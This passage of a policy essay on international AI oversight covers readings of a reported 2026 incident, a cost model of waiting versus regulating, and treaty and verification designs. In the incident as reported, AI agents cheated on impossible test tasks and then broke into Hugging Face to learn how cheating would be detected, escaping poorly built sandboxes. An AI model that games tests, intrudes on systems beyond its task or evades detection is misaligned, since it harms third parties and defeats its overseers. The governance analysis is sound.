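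That finding is about averages and national policies. A few disasters could still have led to major reforms while most had no effect. Eight years could also be too short for some results to appear, since nine years passed between the Long Island crash and ICAO's first compulsory audits. And governments are familiar with floods but might learn something new from an unprecedented AI accident. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that harm will automatically bring reform.

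*Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an effective warning would come early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise those who see it. The Hugging Face attack was sudden, but nobody died, and its novelty may not last. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, written in late September, Marcus (2026) cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most not known to have caused real-world harm. If people hear about thousands of harmless incidents, they may take the next one less seriously.

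A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition stops short of the worst outcome, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that engineers will soon fix.

### One attack, several readings

People interpreted the Hugging Face attack in these different ways. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the scientists' letter of October 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes (isolated test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent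 likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* interprets the attack as obedience to an assigned goal and holds the people who set that goal responsible. Some details fit this reading. The article explains that 30 to 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to get the right answers by cheating, then broke into Hugging Face to learn how a grader might detect this, although no such grader existed.

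But obedience of this kind is not very reassuring. OpenAI's staff had not asked the agents to attack another company. According to the same article, more than two months passed before anyone discovered the whole pattern of behaviour, and the discovery was largely accidental. An agent that pursues an ordinary goal by breaking into computers can do as much damage as one with a goal of its own.

According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*, Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" and said controlled tests had been producing such behaviour for months. He expected more attacks if developers continued on the same path. The scientists' letter asked organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight.

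The language used to describe the attack also affected how alarming it seemed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, criticised it and quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also found it misleading but agreed that companies must greatly improve their tests and sandboxes. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed the early panic on people who repeated the industry's claims about its own products. The industry may well benefit from such claims, but the story did not begin as an advertisement, because Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

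Even if LeCun is right about the cause, oversight is still necessary. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, also rejects the idea that the software had a will of its own, but she concludes that companies should have to test software before release, report incidents and be liable for foreseeable harm. Similarly, if a plane crashes because a mechanic left out a bolt, the cause is human error, but governments still have good reason to inspect maintenance.

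Bengio and LeCun disagree mainly about whether better engineering can contain future agents. If the sandboxes failed only because of careless design, competent engineers can fix them, and national rules may be enough. If more capable agents will escape even well-designed sandboxes, the danger will grow and better engineering will only delay it. The July attack can't settle this, because the sandboxes were poor. Escapes from sandboxes that outside experts had already checked would be much better evidence for Bengio's view, and a long record without such escapes would support LeCun's. Companies would have to let the experts inspect their sandboxes to produce either kind of evidence.

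### A simple model of waiting

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how these arguments fit together. Suppose frontier AI has a probability p = 0.1 of causing a large harm D unless states control it. Controls cost C, including the value of any benefits they delay, and avert a share e = 0.5 of the harm.

States that act now bear C whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, they also suffer the half of the harm that the controls don't prevent.

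States that wait pay for controls only if a warning leads them to adopt some. For waiting to work, a warning must come before the harm (a probability of 0.6), governments must heed it (0.5), and they must get the necessary powers in time (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives q = 0.15, so if the danger is real, waiting has only a 15% chance of working. When it works, states avert harm of eD and pay C for the controls.

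A third option is to wait with a weak regime in place. It costs k and doesn't prevent any harm by itself, but its staff, reports and legal procedures raise the chance of getting powers in time from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes q = 0.27.

| Policy | Expected loss | Harm is 15 times the cost of control (D = 15C) | Harm is 50 times the cost (D = 50C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | C + p(1 − e)D | 1.75C | 3.50C |
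| Wait | pD − pq(eD − C), with q = 0.15 | 1.40C | 4.64C |
| Wait with a weak regime | The same with q = 0.27, plus k | 1.32C + k | 4.35C + k |

If the harm is 15 times the cost of control, waiting is better than acting, because controls would cost C and avert an expected 0.75C of harm. If the harm is 50 times the cost, acting is clearly better. With these probabilities, acting becomes better than plain waiting when the harm exceeds about 23 times the cost.

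The weak regime is worth having only if it costs much less than full control. It improves on plain waiting if its cost is below about 8% of the cost of full control in the smaller-harm case, or below about 29% in the larger-harm case. At 5%, it would be the best of the three options for harms between about 10 and 25 times the cost of control.

For much larger harms, waiting under the weak regime is a poor substitute for acting now. When D = 50C, waiting would need about a 63% chance of success to match immediate action. Even if powers always arrived in time, the chance of success (q) would reach only 30%, because 40% of real dangers would come without a warning and governments would ignore half the warnings they got. Requiring companies to report incidents could make warnings more common and governments more likely to act on them, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

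The result also depends heavily on p, the chance of danger. When D = 50C, acting now is better than waiting if p is above about 5%. Even if all the other numbers were agreed, someone who shares LeCun's view would put p far below 5% and wait, while many of the scientists who signed the letter would presumably put it above 5% and act now.

The model can also account for the risk that early rules target the wrong danger. Suppose rules written now would avert only a quarter of the harm, while rules based on later evidence would avert half. When D = 50C, acting now would cost 4.75C, slightly more than waiting.

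The model leaves out false alarms. Even if AI is not dangerous, a frightening incident could push governments into expensive controls. If that happened 10% of the time under plain waiting, the expected loss would rise by 0.09C. A weak regime would also speed up the response to false alarms, perhaps raising the rate to 18% and the added loss to 0.16C. When D = 15C, that increase would cancel nearly all of the regime's advantage, even before counting the cost of the regime itself.

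A weak regime could also make governments complacent. They might ignore a warning because they assume the new body is dealing with it, or because joining that body has already satisfied their voters. If the chance that they heed a warning fell from 50% to about 28%, the weak regime would work no better than plain waiting and would still cost k.

Harm in this model is also all or nothing, which is rarely true in practice. Smaller attacks can do damage for years while governments wait, which makes waiting more harmful than the table suggests. But late controls may still prevent some harm, so missing the deadline would not always mean failure.

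Finally, the model treats all states as one decision-maker with one set of costs. The United States and China would pay most of the cost of controlling frontier AI, but an escaped AI system could do damage anywhere. So each might rationally wait even when acting would be better for the world as a whole.

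## Agreements on AI designed to grow stronger

Proposals for AI agreements take five broad approaches, which differ in what they require at first and how they gain power.

| Design | Duties at the start | How it gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Small start | Report incidents and agree on common standards | States meet when a model crosses an agreed threshold, and may add duties |
| Framework convention | Accept general aims and support a permanent body | Later protocols |
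| Triggers | Test models against agreed thresholds | Duties written in advance take effect when a model crosses a threshold |
| Access in return for inspection | Accept checks in order to buy chips or sell AI products | Refusal costs more as more countries join |
| Strong powers at once | Stop the largest training runs and admit inspectors | It has most of its powers from the first day |

### Small starts and framework conventions

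The 21-country statement and the scientists' letter of 2026 each contain parts of the least demanding design. Under this design, governments would make companies report serious incidents, and would keep a shared register and agree on standards for testing and containing models. An international body would call states together when a model crossed an agreed threshold.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a start could lead to inspections. National institutes would first test models and share what they learn. Governments would then agree on common standards at the AI summits, check whether companies follow them, and finally try out audits of data centres. Belfield expects companies to support common standards to avoid repeating the same tests for a dozen governments, and governments to support them to stop other countries from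 gaining by cutting corners.

This pressure may fade before any inspections begin. Companies that would rather fill in one form than twelve have no reason to welcome inspectors who check it. A body that can only call meetings also can't make the participants decide anything. Belfield responds that the IAEA began small too, but he notes that states took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its standard inspection text.

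A framework convention would give the body a firmer legal basis. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the case for such a convention made by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas. A convention can set precise duties where governments already agree and leave other duties vague until governments know more. Other researchers have listed nine protocols that could follow, including ones on sharing AI's benefits and dealing with its global risks.

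The main objection is that reluctant states can join the convention and then decline every protocol. Villalobos and Maas recommend that the first treaty list the planned protocols with a timetable for negotiating them, set up the verification body immediately, and offer members benefits such as market access. Even if a timetable makes governments negotiate, they may not agree, as the failed talks on biological inspections showed. Setting up the verification body early is probably the most valuable recommendation, since its staff could test inspection methods while diplomats negotiated.

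### Commitments that wait for a trigger

Under a trigger design, parties promise in advance to take certain actions if a specified event occurs. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments". A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the developer can't provide them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get this help from it.

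Scholefield and her co-authors propose a treaty with a similar condition. If a model's training compute exceeded a set amount, companies could develop it only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the model, the company's security and its management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Much of the treaty's power would therefore be written into it from the start, but would affect only the few companies that train the largest models.

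Compute is a convenient trigger because officials can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a compute-based "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs above a critical size. But researchers disagree about the right size. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

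A trigger based on what a model can do would be more direct, but the tests are immature. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may be safe too. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests designing tests around evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help. Even a failed test is less reassuring if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

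One reply is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two advocates of strict controls, want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. They concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions, so regulators would have to rely on broader risk assessments. The burden of proof matters because many test results will be unclear. When a result is unclear, a developer would have to stop under this rule, but could continue if officials had to prove danger.

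### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield would support his inspection agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that follow the agency's standards and accept its monitoring. He borrows the idea from the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards on it.

Chips are well suited to this because they go out of date quickly. A country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years, so it would need to stay on good terms with the sellers. By Belfield's count, the relevant chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made, and a register of their owners could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Under another proposal in Scholefield's review, an international organisation would certify countries, and certified countries would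 restrict trade in AI products with the rest, much as the United States limits flights by airlines from countries with poor safety ratings.

This design puts the most pressure on countries that import chips and the least on the countries that most need inspecting. The United States designs most of the chips, and Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He accepts that China might see the agreement as hostile and that other buyers might resent a system that divides countries into two classes. He replies that American export controls already cut China off from the chips, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This would work only if the United States were willing to trade chips for inspections, and in November 2026 it was moving to restrict sales further.

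Smuggling could also weaken the bargain. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered it relatively small. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably been smuggled into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. If the higher figure is right, the sellers have already lost much of their control.

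### Strong powers from the first day

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to do so safely. They think building it sooner would probably lead to human extinction. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

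The 2025 draft sorts new training runs by size.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in under three hours. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. The draft would let people keep using those models but restrict further training of them.

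Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in declared and monitored data centres. The draft also bans some research, because better methods would make the compute limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations could, after a little over four years, produce a model that would need 10^24 today.

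Despite these restrictions, the draft's rules on challenge inspections are weaker than those of the chemical weapons treaty. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas the chemical treaty gives the accused country no vote. Once the council agrees, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, which is faster than under the chemical treaty, but the draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year. Scher and colleagues rely partly on separate checks by American and Chinese intelligence agencies and on continuous monitoring of declared sites by inspectors.

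They give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Meanwhile chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres.

However, Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the full treaty. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments would next test ways to verify limits on training before putting the full treaty into effect. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical but say that arms control has historically developed in similar stages.

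Neither government is likely to sign the full treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist. They want a text ready in case it appears. Enforcement is a more serious problem. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres used to pursue superintelligence, even in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that states already use force to stop weapons programmes, so a treaty may as well set limits on it. They cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors lost much of their access because of those attacks. Governments might accept that risk if they were convinced superintelligence would kill everyone, but any that doubted this would think the treaty made war more likely.

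### What inspectors would examine

All five designs eventually need someone to check that members keep their promises. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment (chip features, cable taps and sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviewed staff and national intelligence agencies). Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others, so a cheating state would have to evade all six.

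If each of the three layers that rely on people missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the failures would often be related. For example, a government that gave a secret project to a small, loyal military team might defeat all three layers at once.

The table shows what inspectors could do with each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What works now | What needs development |
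|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counting them on site and comparing the total with sales records | Chips that can securely prove where they are |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and visits | Sensors that can tell training from other work even when the owner is trying to hide it |
| Records of training runs | Reading the logs and questioning the people who kept them | Repeating part of a run on computers that both sides trust |
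| Models | Testing them with the developer's cooperation | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, and tests that find every serious danger |
| Staff | Interviews and confidential channels for whistleblowers | Reliable protection for people whose own government is cheating |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the methods it surveys would need years of research, but argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a chip could one day prove its location by how fast it answers a signal. Signals travel about 200 km through fibre cable in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 km away. Today an owner might extract the chip's secret key and use it to fake the reply from somewhere else. Inspectors can avoid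 this problem by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

Physical access can also help inspectors prevent training without reading anyone's code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out much less. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment. If no method gives enough assurance, the 2025 draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors watch.

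Records are useful only if they account for nearly all of a data centre's work. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. By the figures in the draft treaty, a training run at the 10^24 limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or just under 4% of that. Auditors who matched 97% of the hours to permitted work could rule out a complete run at that site that month, though the owner could still spread a run over two months. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unmatched 3% would be enough for seven runs. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty in large plutonium plants.

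Even inspectors on site wouldn't know what a model can do, and they can't visit a site they haven't found. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train one model together. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to locate and declare every group of more than 16 H100s. But Scher and colleagues estimate in the same document that authorities would register groups of 10,000 on the first day, groups of 100 after about 100 days, and groups of 16 only in the second year.

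The monitoring equipment may take longer. By one 2025 estimate, secure monitoring built into chips would still take two to five years to develop, and fitting it to existing chips might take another year or two. Governments could pay for this work now without agreeing on any treaty.

### One test result under two voting rules

Suppose 40 states, including the United States and China, sign an agreement with a trigger based on hacking ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network in at least half of its attempts at a standard test, inspectors may gain the right to visit the developer's data centres and check how it contains its models. A national institute tests a new American model, which succeeds in five of ten attempts, and the institute reports that the model has reached the threshold.

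The developer reasonably objects that the result was luck. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on average would still succeed at least five times in about 37% of ten-attempt tests. With 100 attempts, it would succeed at least half the time in only about 3% of tests. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of attempts and name someone to confirm the result.

Choosing that person or body is difficult. According to Scholefield and colleagues, institutes may get the access and security clearance for the deepest tests only on models from their own country. An American institute might then have to certify that an American company's model had crossed the threshold, and officials in Washington could delay its report. A panel from several countries would be more independent. The agreement could give it 14 days to repeat the test, and count the threshold as crossed if the company or its government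 refused access.

Say the panel confirms the result. Of the 40 governments, 22 want inspections, 14 oppose them and 4 would rather not take a position.

| | Inspections need a vote | Inspections begin unless a majority objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Two-thirds of the votes cast, or 24 of 36 | At least 21 of the 40 members must object within 14 days |
| Outcome | 22 votes in favour, so no inspections | 14 objections, so inspections begin |
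| Effect of delay | Helps opponents | Helps supporters |
| Opponents' best chance to delay | The meeting, its agenda and the vote | The panel's confirmation of the test |

The same opinions among governments produce opposite results depending on whether inspections need a vote or go ahead by default. If they need a vote, opponents can ask for another study or insist on consensus, as opponents of the Swiss proposal on reactor safety did. Under the default rule, opponents have two weeks to persuade seven more governments to object, and silence counts in favor of inspections. The Montreal Protocol used this kind of default for its first 50% cut in CFCs.

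A default rule would shift the political fight to the panel, because governments that expected to lose would try to influence who sat on it and what counted as a standard test. False alarms would also do more harm, because a mistaken result would automatically trigger inspections. The agreement could limit both problems by letting the new rights expire after six months unless members renewed them.

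The 2025 draft treaty has a similar rule for emergencies. The head of its technical body can immediately change the compute limits, the number of chips that must be declared or the list of restricted research. Officials could respond to a dangerous test result within hours, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

Suppose the United States refuses to admit the inspectors. If the vote failed, the refusal breaks no rule, but under the default rule it is a breach, and the other members can respond together, for example by restricting sales of American AI products. They still can't force the United States to let the inspectors in, and many would fear American retaliation. The refusal would also give China an excuse to refuse inspectors when its own companies' models crossed the threshold.

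Each of the two countries can foresee this and may sign only if it gets a veto. With a veto, the default rule would produce the same result here as the failed vote. A narrower automatic right would let the panel learn less but might be easier for a major power to accept. The trigger could oblige the developer to let the panel test the model further on the developer's own computers, while visits to data centres would still need a vote.

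### When a weak body takes the place of a strong one

Under any of the gradual designs, governments might feel they have done enough and stop after the first stage. Companies could advertise their membership as proof that their models are safe. The body's staff might avoid embarrassing the governments that pay them.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged reports for decades and still have no inspectors, though opposition from powerful states explains this better than the exchange of reports does. Similarly, a weak AI body would not have displaced a strong one in 2026, because the United States opposed both. The risk of displacement is greater later, if a serious incident makes governments willing to do more and they only enlarge an existing forum.

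Drafters can reduce the risk by having the body publish a yearly list of what it could not check, much as the IAEA declines to draw conclusions about some states. They could also set aside money for verification research in the first agreement, so that governments couldn't later use a lack of tools as a reason to delay inspections.

An expiry date on the whole agreement would put pressure on members to negotiate, but they could lose everything, including the incident register. Attaching the date to a limit on inspectors would be safer. For example, a clause that confined inspectors to declared data centres could lapse after five years unless members renewed it. States that wanted to keep the body weak would then have to win a vote to renew the clause.

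A published list of next steps would also make it easier to see when progress had stopped. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage in Scher and colleagues' path. The next items in that stage are yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. By late November, neither government had announced either.
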